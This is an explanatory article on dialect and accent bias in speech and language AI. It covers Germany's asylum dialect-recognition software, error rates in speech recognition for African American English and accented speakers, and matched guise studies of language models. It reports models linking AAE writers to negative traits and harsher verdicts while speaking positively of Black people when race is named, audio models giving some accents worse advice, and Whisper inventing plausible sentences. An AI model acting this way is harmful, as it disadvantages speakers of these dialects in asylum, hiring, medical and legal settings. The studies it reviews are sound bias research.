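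Linguists object that dialects cross borders. A BAMF official gave Scheel the example of Daraa, a Syrian town near Jordan. People on both sides of the border speak alike, but at the time Germany gave Syrians refugee status and regarded Jordan as safe. An applicant from Jordan who claimed to be from Daraa would pass the test even if the program recognised every dialect correctly. Mark Liberman directs the archive that supplied most of the training data. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, he called drawing sharp lines between spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto "probably pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on Persian languages.

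People also change the way they speak. Someone who grew up in Sudan and spent ten years in Egypt may mix the two dialects, and many refugees have lived in several countries before they reach Germany. When MPs raised this in 2018, the government answered that a speaker's acquired language skills were irrelevant because the software concentrated on pronunciation. This reply is weak because pronunciation can also shift after a move. BAMF says it uses DIAS only for people who speak one of the dialects it covers, but officials would have little need for the test if they already knew which dialect an applicant spoke.

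The main legal objection is that speech is not evidence of nationality. Manzotti notes that nationality is a legal status, while speech can at most show where a person has spent a long time among other speakers. A child of Syrian parents who grows up in Cairo may sound Egyptian and still be Syrian. Manzotti also sees a double standard, because BAMF runs the test whenever an applicant cannot prove their nationality beyond doubt, but then relies on a program that is often wrong.

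Applicants have little chance of contesting a score. They can disagree with it in the interview and offer other evidence, but they took the test because they had no valid passport, which would have been the best evidence. They cannot find out how the program classified their recording or how much the result counted. When MPs asked in 2022 whether applicants could demand a second test or a linguist's opinion, the government mentioned only the reports that BAMF itself may order in exceptional cases. According to a Verfassungsblog article, no court cases about DIAS were known to be pending in June 2026. The article also describes a freedom of information request that BAMF answered briefly and evasively, although it did disclose that it last properly checked the quality of its training data in 2023.

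Other governments are interested all the same. In 2022 BAMF was running a language analysis pilot with Austria, Finland, Greece, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland to test whether the countries could exchange speech samples. BAMF demonstrated DIAS in Norway and Switzerland but did not let anyone else use it. In 2023 the EU's asylum agency announced that it would develop a shared system over ten years, with software for a first check and human analysts for a second. Manzotti expects it to resemble DIAS and fears that border officials would use it in the first days after people arrive to decide who goes into a faster procedure with fewer safeguards.

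### What voice assistants may infer

Companies that make voice assistants have reasons to avoid such judgements. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, processes speech directly, so it has access to a user's accent as well as their words. According to the GPT-4o system card, a document about the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI trained the model to refuse "ungrounded inference", meaning guesses about things that a voice cannot establish, such as race, intelligence or criminal history. OpenAI classed accent and nationality as "sensitive trait attribution" because it thought that one could plausibly determine them from audio. The model was meant to answer these requests cautiously, for example by saying that a speaker sounds as if they have a British accent. An early version handled 60% of requests as intended, and the released version handled 84%.

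Under these rules, GPT-4o could name an applicant's likely dialect, as DIAS does, but should refuse to guess their race. Putting nationality in the same category as accent is harder to justify, for the reason Manzotti gives. The rules also cover only what the model tells the user. The text models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested seldom named a user's race when asked, yet one still wrote a story that assumed the user's race. A voice model that refuses to name a speaker's race could also make such assumptions in its other responses.

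## Speech recognition errors and accent scores

A speech system can treat people unfairly without naming their race or accent. Sometimes it gets their words wrong. It may also get every word right and still give them a lower score or a less useful answer because of how they sound. Researchers find transcription errors by comparing the system's transcript with a careful human one. To test for accent bias, they keep the words the same and vary only the accent. They also have to check the transcript, because a misheard word could explain a bad score.

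### Word error rate

The standard measure of transcription errors is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said.

Suppose someone says "he be workin' late 'cause he a pastor" and the system writes "he working late 'cause he is a pasture". It has left out "be", added "is" and replaced "pastor" with "pasture". If "working" counts as a correct spelling of "workin'", the system has made three errors on eight spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/8, or 37.5%.

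The three errors count equally, but some do more damage than others. Most readers would notice that "pasture" is a mistake. The added "is" turns African American English (AAE) into Standard American English (SAE) without changing the meaning. Leaving out "be" changes the meaning from usually working late to working late now, and a reader who sees only the transcript has no reason to suspect this. The measure can also exceed 100%, because a system can add any number of words that nobody said.

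### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those for white speakers.

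These figures describe systems that the companies have since replaced, but the study also offers evidence about the cause of the errors. The Black speakers lived in three places. In Rochester, New York, their median error rate was 20%, about the same as for white speakers in Sacramento (18%), while in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, it was 38%. In a sample of the recordings, speakers in Princeville used about four times as many AAE features per word as those in Rochester. Black men also used more AAE features than Black women and had a higher average WER (41% compared with 30%). The systems seem to have had trouble with the dialect, and so with Black speakers to the extent that they used it. But only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester, too few to draw firm conclusions about the city.

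Speech recognition systems have traditionally combined a language model with an acoustic model, which estimates the sounds in a recording. The gap could arise because the acoustic model fails to recognise AAE pronunciation, or because the language model assigns too low a probability to AAE words and grammar.

Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether the systems lacked words that Black speakers used. They listed every word in a system's transcripts and calculated what share of the words people had actually said were on the list. For Google, the list included 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words white speakers said, so missing words could not explain the gap in error rates.

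For grammar, the researchers used perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that are plausible at each point according to a language model. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50, and a lower figure means the text is easier to predict. The companies had not released their language models, so the researchers used public ones, including GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305 and "he's a pastor" only 67, which shows that GPT-2 gave AAE grammar a lower probability. Over whole recordings, though, perplexity averaged 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, at least partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. If the commercial language models were similar, the Black speakers should have been easier for them to transcribe.

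The last test compared Black and white speakers saying the same short phrases. The systems were again twice as likely to misunderstand Black speakers, according to Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*. Vocabulary and grammar can't explain a difference between identical phrases, so the researchers concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap.

This is a strong argument, but matching the words does not remove differences in the microphone and the room, which also affect how a recording sounds. The interviews with Black and white speakers came from two separate research projects, and Changye Li and colleagues warned in a 2024 paper that such differences in origin can distort the comparison.

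### Which sounds and words go wrong

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from a single project in Washington State. Sixteen people, four from each of four ethnic groups, read lists of words in the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers tested the commercial speech recognition systems in 2022.

| System | Black speakers, WER (%) | White speakers, WER (%) | Chicano speakers, WER (%) | Yakama speakers, WER (%) |
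|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 26 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 23 | 21 |

The Yakama are a Native American people of the region. White speakers had the lowest average error rate, but the pattern varied a lot by system. IBM's system had the same error rate for Black and white speakers and did far worse with Chicano speakers, while Google's did worst with Black speakers. With only four people in each group, one unusual voice can shift a group's error rate by several points. Reading a list also brings out fewer dialect features than conversation does, so the gaps may be larger in everyday use.

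The researchers then looked for pronunciations that might have caused the errors. Many people in the western United States pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, but some of the speakers pronounced them differently, and the systems sometimes wrote "cot" when these speakers said "caught". Other errors involved "pin" and "pen", which sound the same in many varieties of AAE, and groups of consonants at the end of a word, as when "next" became "neck".

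Scott and colleagues conclude that such differences, especially in vowels, are the main source of the disparity. Their counts are too small to support this. Apple's system made 1,854 errors with Black speakers, and the three features for which they published counts coincided with at most 13 of them. An earlier study of the region by their co-author Alicia Wassink offers better support. It attributed up to 20% of errors to features of this kind, though that would still leave most errors unexplained.

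In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) examined two common features of AAE in 34 hours of interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, recorded in 1968 and 1969. One was dropping the last consonant of a group, so that "cold" sounds like "coal", and the other was saying "-in" for "-ing". Each feature raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, an older open model that turns sound directly into letters, by about two to four percentage points. The effect was statistically significant but small compared with the total error rates of 30% to 53% that other researchers have measured when using this model on AAE.

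Shorter words are easier to confuse. "Test" without its final "t" is one sound away from 21 other words, including "guess" and "ten", and the software needs the rest of the sentence to choose between them. When Mojarad and Tang added a language model, errors on the words they were studying fell from 12,734 to 8,283. But they had trained it partly on transcripts of the same interviews, so an ordinary language model would probably help less.

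Pronunciation is only part of the explanation. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier work by Joshua Martin and Tang, who found that speech recognition systems made more errors on sentences with habitual "be". Koenecke's test of grammar could miss such a problem, because an average over whole recordings can hide errors on one construction.

### Newer systems

The most recent speech recognition systems connect the audio to a large language model. They make fewer errors overall, but they might turn dialect into standard English, because language models learn mostly from standard English text. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested whether these systems widen the racial gap. They compared nine open models: wav2vec 2.0, three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper, and five newer systems built on large language models. One of their collections contained about 26,000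 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences.

Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group in all nine models. These are some of the results:

| Model | Black speakers, WER (%) | White speakers, WER (%) | Highest group's WER divided by lowest group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25 | 9.42 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45 | 2.79 | 3.03 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B was the most accurate model for Black speakers, yet it made three times as many errors with them as with white speakers. The commercial systems in the 2020 study made less than twice as many, but their gap in error rates was larger, at 16 percentage points compared with less than 6 here. The two studies are not directly comparable, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, but they show why a single measure is not enough. A Black user of Qwen gets a better transcript than a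 Black user of Whisper, but is at a greater disadvantage compared with white users.

Whisper had a small gap between Black and white speakers, but it did poorly on both compared with the group it transcribed best, whose word error rate (WER) was only about 3.3%. Wav2vec 2.0 had the lowest ratio of error rates between groups, 1.58, because its error rates were high for every group. Its WER for Black speakers was 41.6%.

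The large language models did not make the racial gap worse. Granite-Speech-8B, which contains one, had a ratio of 2.28, lower than that of any version of Whisper. But this doesn't show whether such systems "correct" AAE, because people reading prepared sentences aloud use the grammar on the page. The recordings can test how well a system transcribes a Black speaker's pronunciation, but they can hardly test how it handles AAE grammar such as "he be workin'".

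Larger models were not always better for speakers with other accents. On Indian-accented English, the small, medium and large versions of Whisper had WERs of 17.6%, 13.2% and 19.0%. Just over half of the large version's errors were words that nobody had said. It turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", and in another recording it repeated "the 1st day of" over and over. Anyone would spot the repetition, but the invented sentence is more dangerous because it sounds normal. With American accents, the large version added fewer than one word in a hundred.

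When the researchers inserted a pause a quarter as long as the recording, the smallest Whisper model's WER for African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while its WER for Canadian accents barely changed. The ratio between the highest and lowest WERs across accents rose from 3.2 to 15. Very heavy interference narrowed most gaps because the models then did badly with everyone.

Standard tests can hide these problems. All nine models that Ginjala and colleagues examined had a WER of 3.5% or less on LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of recordings. Wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 1.79% on LibriSpeech but 32.15% on the more varied American speakers. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, reviewed 44 papers and found that every stage of development can disadvantage AAE speakers. Developers collect too little AAE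 speech, the people who label it may not know the dialect, and tests based on standard English then fail to reveal the resulting errors. Efforts to collect better speech data are under way.

### What a bad transcript costs the speaker

The consequences of a recognition error depend on who uses the transcript. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) lists job interviews, reading tests in schools, medical appointments and court proceedings among the current uses of speech recognition. Some companies automatically score applicants' recorded answers for clarity, keywords or sentiment. If the software mishears a keyword, the applicant can lose points for a correct answer.

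*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of medical uses, reports that systems from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by leaving them out or distorting them. Patients may use these sounds to answer yes or no. Losing one adds very little to the word error rate of a long appointment, but it could remove the answer to a question about an allergy. The review also found that commercial systems misheard or invented filler words more often with Black speakers.

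Errors can also lower people's opinion of the speaker. In *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026), 207 Americans watched one-minute extracts from talks by South Asian men about their businesses. The researchers used AI to give each speaker an American or an Indian accent while leaving his appearance and words unchanged. Each participant heard only one accent and watched two videos, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors. The errors were real ones made by Google Meet, the least accurate of the seven services the researchers tried, with an average WER of 31%.

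Participants rated the speaker and the content from 1 to 5:

| Accent | Speaker, accurate subtitles | Speaker, subtitles with errors | Content, accurate subtitles | Content, subtitles with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 3.88 | 3.43 | 4.26 | 3.80 |
| Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 | 4.21 | 3.87 |

Bad subtitles lowered the speakers' ratings by about half a point. Viewers thought the speakers were less clear and knew less about their subject, although the sound was the same. An earlier study by Seoyoung Kim and colleagues found no such effect, but it used different people for each accent, so differences in their appearance and manner could have hidden the effect.

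The accent itself made no significant difference, and errors did not hurt speakers with an Indian accent more than the others. Subtitles could still be unfair, because the experiment used the same errors with both accents. Outside the laboratory, people whose accents the software handles badly will get more errors, and each error may count against them. The experiment may also have missed a real accent penalty, since the artificial American voices still sounded somewhat Indian and listeners in a preliminary test heard only a small difference.

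Users adapt to voice systems that misrecognise their speech. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson, including Black, Creole, Caribbean Hispanic and Native American speakers. Most felt that voice technology did not take their cultural background into account and that they constantly had to adjust to it. They repeated themselves, overpronounced words or switched to a more standard way of speaking. Many realised that developers had not designed the systems for people like them, but still felt inadequate when the systems failed.

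The survey had no comparison group of SAE speakers, who also get annoyed with voice assistants, so it can't show how much of this frustration is due to dialect. Kadoma and colleagues cite an experiment by Kimi Wenzel and others in which Black participants felt more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem than white participants after speech recognition errors.

The usual statistics don't measure this extra effort. If someone says a sentence three times and finally gets a perfect transcript by imitating a newsreader, the last attempt has a WER of zero.

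### Worse answers for the same words

Older voice assistants convert speech into text and then pass the text to a language model. The transcript doesn't record the speaker's accent, so the accent can do harm only by causing transcription errors. Audio models such as GPT-4o process the sound itself. They can detect hesitation or sarcasm that a transcript would lose, but the accent can also influence their answers, even when they recognize every word correctly.

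Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, tested whether a speaker's accent affects how helpful a model's replies are. They wrote 40 questions, made a second version of each with hesitations, and used voice cloning to produce every version in six accents, each with a male and a female voice. They gave the 960 recordings to three audio models and collected 2,880 replies. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged the replies in three ways. It received only the text of the questions and replies, with no information about the accents.

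First, it rated each reply from 1 to 5. Accent had no significant overall effect on how helpful (p = 0.33), polite, formal or condescending the replies were. Second, it compared replies to the same question in pairs. The replies to Eastern European accents won 142 comparisons and lost 192, not counting ties (p = 0.007), and did worse against every other accent. Third, it saw all six replies together and chose the best and the worst. Again, no accent differed significantly from American English.

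The different results of the first two methods are easy to reconcile. Many replies got a 3, and a direct comparison brings out any slight differences in quality between replies with the same score. The third method's results are harder to reconcile with the second's, because the third method also involved a comparison.

The researchers therefore asked 18 people to choose the most and least helpful replies from sets of four. The participants rated replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below those to American English, which suggests that Gemini had underestimated the differences. Replies to Indian English were rated highest, so not all accents from outside the United States and Britain were penalized. Politeness hardly varied, but poorly rated replies were usually shorter and more generic. A user who received one could not have known that someone else had received better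 advice.

Each combination of accent and gender came from a single speaker's voice, so the models may have reacted to something other than accent or gender in the voice of the Eastern European woman, which got the least helpful replies. One of the three models, LFM2-Audio, also had trouble with transcription, with a word error rate (WER) of 15.1% for Southern British accents and 57.4% for Eastern European ones. The helpfulness of its replies differed most between the same two accents, and some of that difference may be due to mishearing. However, its WER figures are unreliable because it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it, which contributed to a WER of 116.2% for Indian accents.

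The other two models transcribed all six accents about equally well. One of them, Qwen3-Omni, produced only four of the 879 replies that scored 1 or 2, so the problem is not inevitable in audio models.

When the researchers asked the models to identify the accent, the models nearly always answered American English. They were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The accents may still have affected the models' advice, and developers who test only whether a model can identify an accent would miss any such effect.

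How much a model's answers differ between accents also depends on the task. *VIBE* (2026) tested 11 audio models on real recordings, including a check with 24 speakers of English as a second language. On its measure of this difference, the models averaged 8.25 when they gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. Results about advice therefore don't necessarily apply to hiring. Even with a low average, a small difference in scores can decide who gets an interview when many people compete for one job.

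Accent seems to have the least influence when a question has one right answer. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested audio models on spoken multiple-choice questions. One model answered between 78.75% and 80.5% correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the options mattered more than the accent, lowering the model's accuracy by up to 5.25 percentage points. A company could find almost no accent bias with a test like this and still have a model that gives some customers worse advice.

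### Two disputed assessments

Outside experiments, it is much harder to tell why someone got a low score. In 2017 Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet working in Australia, took the Pearson Test of English for her permanent residence application. She is a native speaker of English and has two university degrees. A computer gave her speech 74 for oral fluency, when she needed 79. She passed the other parts of the test.

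Pearson denied that the test or its scoring software was faulty and pointed out that the Australian government had set a very high standard for applicants like her. The government did choose the threshold, but the software may still have underrated her. One person's score cannot prove that the computer couldn't understand an Irish accent, although newspapers treated it as proof. The software might have misrecognised her words, given her accent a lower mark, or penalised pauses that had nothing to do with her accent. To find out, human examiners would have had to mark the same recording and those of other Irish candidates. Kennedy planned to apply for a more expensive visa as the spouse of an Australian.

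In a second case, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other organisations filed a discrimination complaint in Colorado in March 2025 against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells a video interview platform. They filed it for D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had received good evaluations. According to the complaint, she had to record an automated interview for a promotion, and Intuit refused her request for human captioning. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". The ACLU argued that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf speakers and speakers of dialects such as Native American English.

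Intuit rejected the allegations and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint wrongly assumed that Intuit had used HireVue's AI assessment for this interview. If he is right, the software did not mark down D.K.'s speech. That would not resolve the complaint about captions, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage even if a person judges her answers.

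## The matched guise experiment on language models

A language model that reads text can't mishear a speaker. If it receives the same message in African American English (AAE) and in Standard American English (SAE) and describes the two writers differently, it must be reacting to how they wrote. This is the idea behind matched guise probing, which Hofmann and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in August 2024. They found that language models linked AAE with laziness and stupidity, even though some of the same models described Black people very positively when a prompt mentioned race. Much of the later research on dialect bias in language models builds on their study.

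### Prompts, tweets and models

The researchers put an AAE tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "..." tends to be', and measured the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" as the next word. They did the same with an SAE tweet. The unfinished sentence never mentioned race. Small changes in wording can affect a model's predictions, so they used nine versions of the unfinished sentence and averaged the results.

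Their main set of texts came from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020). It pairs each of 2,019 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE collection with an SAE version written by a paid online worker. AAE speakers checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the SAE version replaces "be" with "am".

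Some pairs match less well. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), a longer preprint of the same study, prints five of the pairs. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep" becomes "I am finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". In another, the SAE version replaces the N-word with "guy". Several SAE versions also add punctuation. A model might therefore react to an offensive word or a missing full stop as well as to the dialect.

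The second set was 2,000 unpaired tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' Black-aligned and white-aligned collections. The tweets differ in topic as well as dialect, so the comparison is less controlled, but it is closer to what would happen if an employer used a model to compare two applicants' social media posts. The main results combine both sets.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. RoBERTa and T5 fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so the researchers placed a gap where the adjective would go. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those rated highly.

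### Scoring an adjective

For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective x is

q(x; v, θ) = (1/n) × Σ log [ P(x | v(a_i); θ) / P(x | v(s_i); θ) ]

Here, θ is the model, v is the unfinished sentence, n is the number of pairs, and a_i and s_i are the AAE and SAE versions of tweet i. For each pair, the formula divides the adjective's probability after the AAE version by its probability after the SAE version and takes the logarithm. The score is the average of these logarithms. It is positive if the model associates the adjective more with AAE and negative if the model associates it more with SAE.

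Here is an example with three pairs, invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Pair | P("lazy") after AAE | P("lazy") after SAE | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average is 0.29. Reversing the logarithm gives 1.34, so "lazy" is typically about 34% more probable after the AAE version, even though it is less probable in the third pair. Because the average uses logarithms, a pair in which the probability doubles and one in which it halves cancel out.

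Because the unpaired tweets have no partners to compare, the researchers add up the probabilities after all the AAE tweets, divide by the total for the SAE tweets and take the logarithm. The figures in the table would give log(1.1/0.9), or 0.20.

Both versions of the score compare an adjective only with itself. A model may use "kind" far more often than "persistent" in any context, but this affects both halves of the ratio and cancels out.

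### The Princeton Trilogy

To compare the models with people, Hofmann and colleagues turned to the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969. Psychologists gave students at Princeton University a list of 84 adjectives and asked them to choose the five that best described each of several ethnic and national groups. A study published in 2012 repeated the exercise with students from the 2000s. Many of the adjectives are not single items in the models' vocabularies, so Hofmann and colleagues could use only 37 of them. These are the five strongest associations among those 37:

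| Source | About Black people, with race named | About writers of AAE, with race unnamed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid | – |
| Students, 1951 | musical, lazy, ignorant, religious, stupid | – |
| Students, 1969 | musical, lazy, sensitive, ignorant, religious | – |
| Students, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive | – |
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
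| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The middle column shows overt bias and the right-hand column covert bias. To measure overt bias, the researchers replaced the tweets with a mention of race, as in "A person who is black tends to be", and compared the results with those for "white". GPT-2 had mostly negative associations in both columns. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had only positive associations when the prompt named the race and only negative ones when it contained AAE.

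The researchers also measured how closely each model's ranking of the adjectives agreed with the students' choices. Suppose the students' top two were "lazy" and "ignorant", and a model ranks "ignorant" fourth and "lazy" fifth. One of the model's first four adjectives is on the students' list (1/4), and two of its first five are (2/5). The average of these fractions is 0.325. The researchers did this calculation for the students' top one, two, three, four and five adjectives, and averaged the results. A perfect match scores 1, and a random order scores about 0.16.

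GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for agreement with the students of 1933 and 0.23 for agreement with those of 2012. T5's score fell from 0.38 to 0.19, and the scores of GPT-2 and RoBERTa also fell. None of the four scored significantly higher against the 2012 students than a random order would. The researchers couldn't include GPT-4 because OpenAI revealed only the five most probable words at each point.

In general, the less favourable an adjective was, the more strongly the models associated it with AAE (a correlation of −0.64). The 1933 students' choices were the least favourable of the four sets, so any ranking that put insults first would probably match them best. This is a simpler explanation for the match than the models having preserved the attitudes of the 1930s. The models' top fives for AAE also lack "musical" and "religious", which the 1933 students did choose.

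Hofmann and colleagues also call the covert stereotypes more negative than any that experiments have recorded from people. Their evidence is a comparison with four groups of students at one elite university, and the first three groups were all male and mostly white. The students described Black Americans as a group, whereas the models described unnamed people who had written in AAE. Students who knew they were describing a racial group may also have held back their worst opinions. It would be fairer to compare the models with people today who are asked to describe the writers of the same tweets.

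Even the apparent improvement in people's attitudes is uncertain. In *Changes and Stagnation in Contemporary Racial Stereotypes*, Ash, Scott and colleagues (2024) call the earlier evidence mixed, because some studies found that stereotypes stayed negative although fewer people believed them. In their own data, they found that the content of the stereotypes has changed.

### Jobs and verdicts

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. On average, an occupation was about 4.5% less probable after AAE text than after SAE text, so the models were less likely to associate AAE speakers with having a job. The occupations most strongly associated with SAE included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most strongly associated with AAE included cook, soldier, guard, singer, musician and comedian.

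The researchers had prestige ratings for 65 of the occupations, on a scale from 1 to 9, from a survey of Americans. Jobs that the models associated more strongly with AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. This evidence comes mainly from the older models. For GPT-3.5 the figure was 2%, which was not statistically significant, partly because the model associated AAE so strongly with music and entertainment. GPT-4 could not be tested because too few of its probabilities were available.

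For the trials, the prompt stated that someone was accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as that person's statement and ended with "He should be", "She should be" or "They should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In a second version, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between "life" and "death".

| Model | Convictions, AAE (%) | Convictions, SAE (%) | Death sentences, AAE (%) | Death sentences, SAE (%) |
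|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| Overall | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

T5 has no conviction figures because its vocabulary lacks the two words. Overall, AAE led to 11% more convictions and 21% more death sentences than SAE, but the smaller RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 gave more death sentences for SAE. The gap in convictions was widest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 18 and 14.5 percentage points. The overall conviction figure doesn't reflect these wide gaps because six of the eight versions in the conviction test were GPT-2 or RoBERTa.

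The size of the gap also depended on which tweets were used. With the paired tweets, it was 8.5 points for convictions and 3 for death sentences. With the unpaired tweets, it was 2.7 points for convictions and 8.5 for death sentences. What people wrote about may therefore have contributed a good deal to the overall gap in death sentences.

A conviction rate of 68.7% means that in 68.7% of cases, the tweet raised the probability of "convicted" relative to that of "acquitted". The researchers divided each outcome's probability by its value without a tweet, because some outcomes are more probable than others whatever the defendant says. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "acquitted" a probability of 3% and "convicted" 1% without a tweet, and that a tweet raises "convicted" to 1.5% and leaves "acquitted" unchanged. The researchers would count this as a conviction, although "acquitted"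 is still twice as probable. The difference in rates between the dialects is therefore informative, but the rates themselves are a poor guide to how often a model would convict anyone.

The same procedure with "high" and "low" IQ gave a similar result. The models classified 67.0% of the AAE writers and 60.3% of the SAE writers as having a low IQ.

### Larger models and human feedback

To test whether the problem disappears as models improve, the researchers needed a single figure for how strongly a model stereotypes AAE speakers. Their measure, stereotype strength, is the average score of the adjectives that the students of 1933 associated with Black Americans minus the average score of the other adjectives. For GPT-3.5 it was 0.187. With natural logarithms, this means that AAE raised the probability of the stereotypical adjectives by about 21% relative to the others. The same calculation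 with race named measures overt stereotypes. A negative figure means that the other adjectives scored higher on average.

| Model | Covert, smallest version | Covert, largest version | Overt, smallest version | Overt, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
| RoBERTa | 0.118 | 0.166 | −0.058 | −0.090 |
| T5 | 0.005 | 0.113 | 0.088 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 (one version) | 0.187 | 0.187 | −0.119 | −0.119 |

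Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models have more covert and less overt prejudice. RoBERTa and T5 fit this pattern, but GPT-2 does not. Its largest version is about 13 times the size of its smallest, yet neither its covert nor its overt prejudice changed much. GPT-3.5 was the only model in the largest size group, and it had also been trained with human feedback, so its result could be due to its size or to the feedback. The evidence that covert prejudice rises steadily with size is therefore modest. There is better evidence that size does not fix the problem, because larger versions predicted AAE text more accurately without becoming less prejudiced. In GPT-2, for example, perplexity on AAE fell from 460 in the smallest version to 296 in the largest.

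The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback, to isolate the effect of that feedback. When the prompt named the race, GPT-3's strongest associations with Black people were "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's began with "brilliant" and "passionate". For AAE, GPT-3's strongest associations were "dirty", "ignorant", "stupid", "loud" and "lazy", and GPT-3.5's were no less negative.

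The researchers then averaged people's ratings of the adjectives, which ranged from −2 for very unfavourable to 2 for very favourable. The average for the overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. (*Nature* prints the first figure without its minus sign, but the preprint's negative figure fits the reported test statistic and the adjectives.) The average for the covert associations rose only slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant.

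Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, but this could be chance (p = 0.3). Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert bias by reducing overt bias. The comparison does not support the stronger claim in the researchers' discussion that models trained with human feedback have more covert prejudice. It also involves only two models, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

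The researchers suggest that developers know about open racism and train models to avoid it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. In a commentary on the study, *AI responds with racism to African American English*, Blodgett and Talat (2024) suggest that other kinds of feedback or other ways of involving people might work better. *Aligning to What?* (2025) later used matched guise probing to examine the effects of training models on feedback.

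### Does AAE itself cause the effect?

The models might simply dislike unusual English. The researchers tested this in several ways, mostly with GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5.

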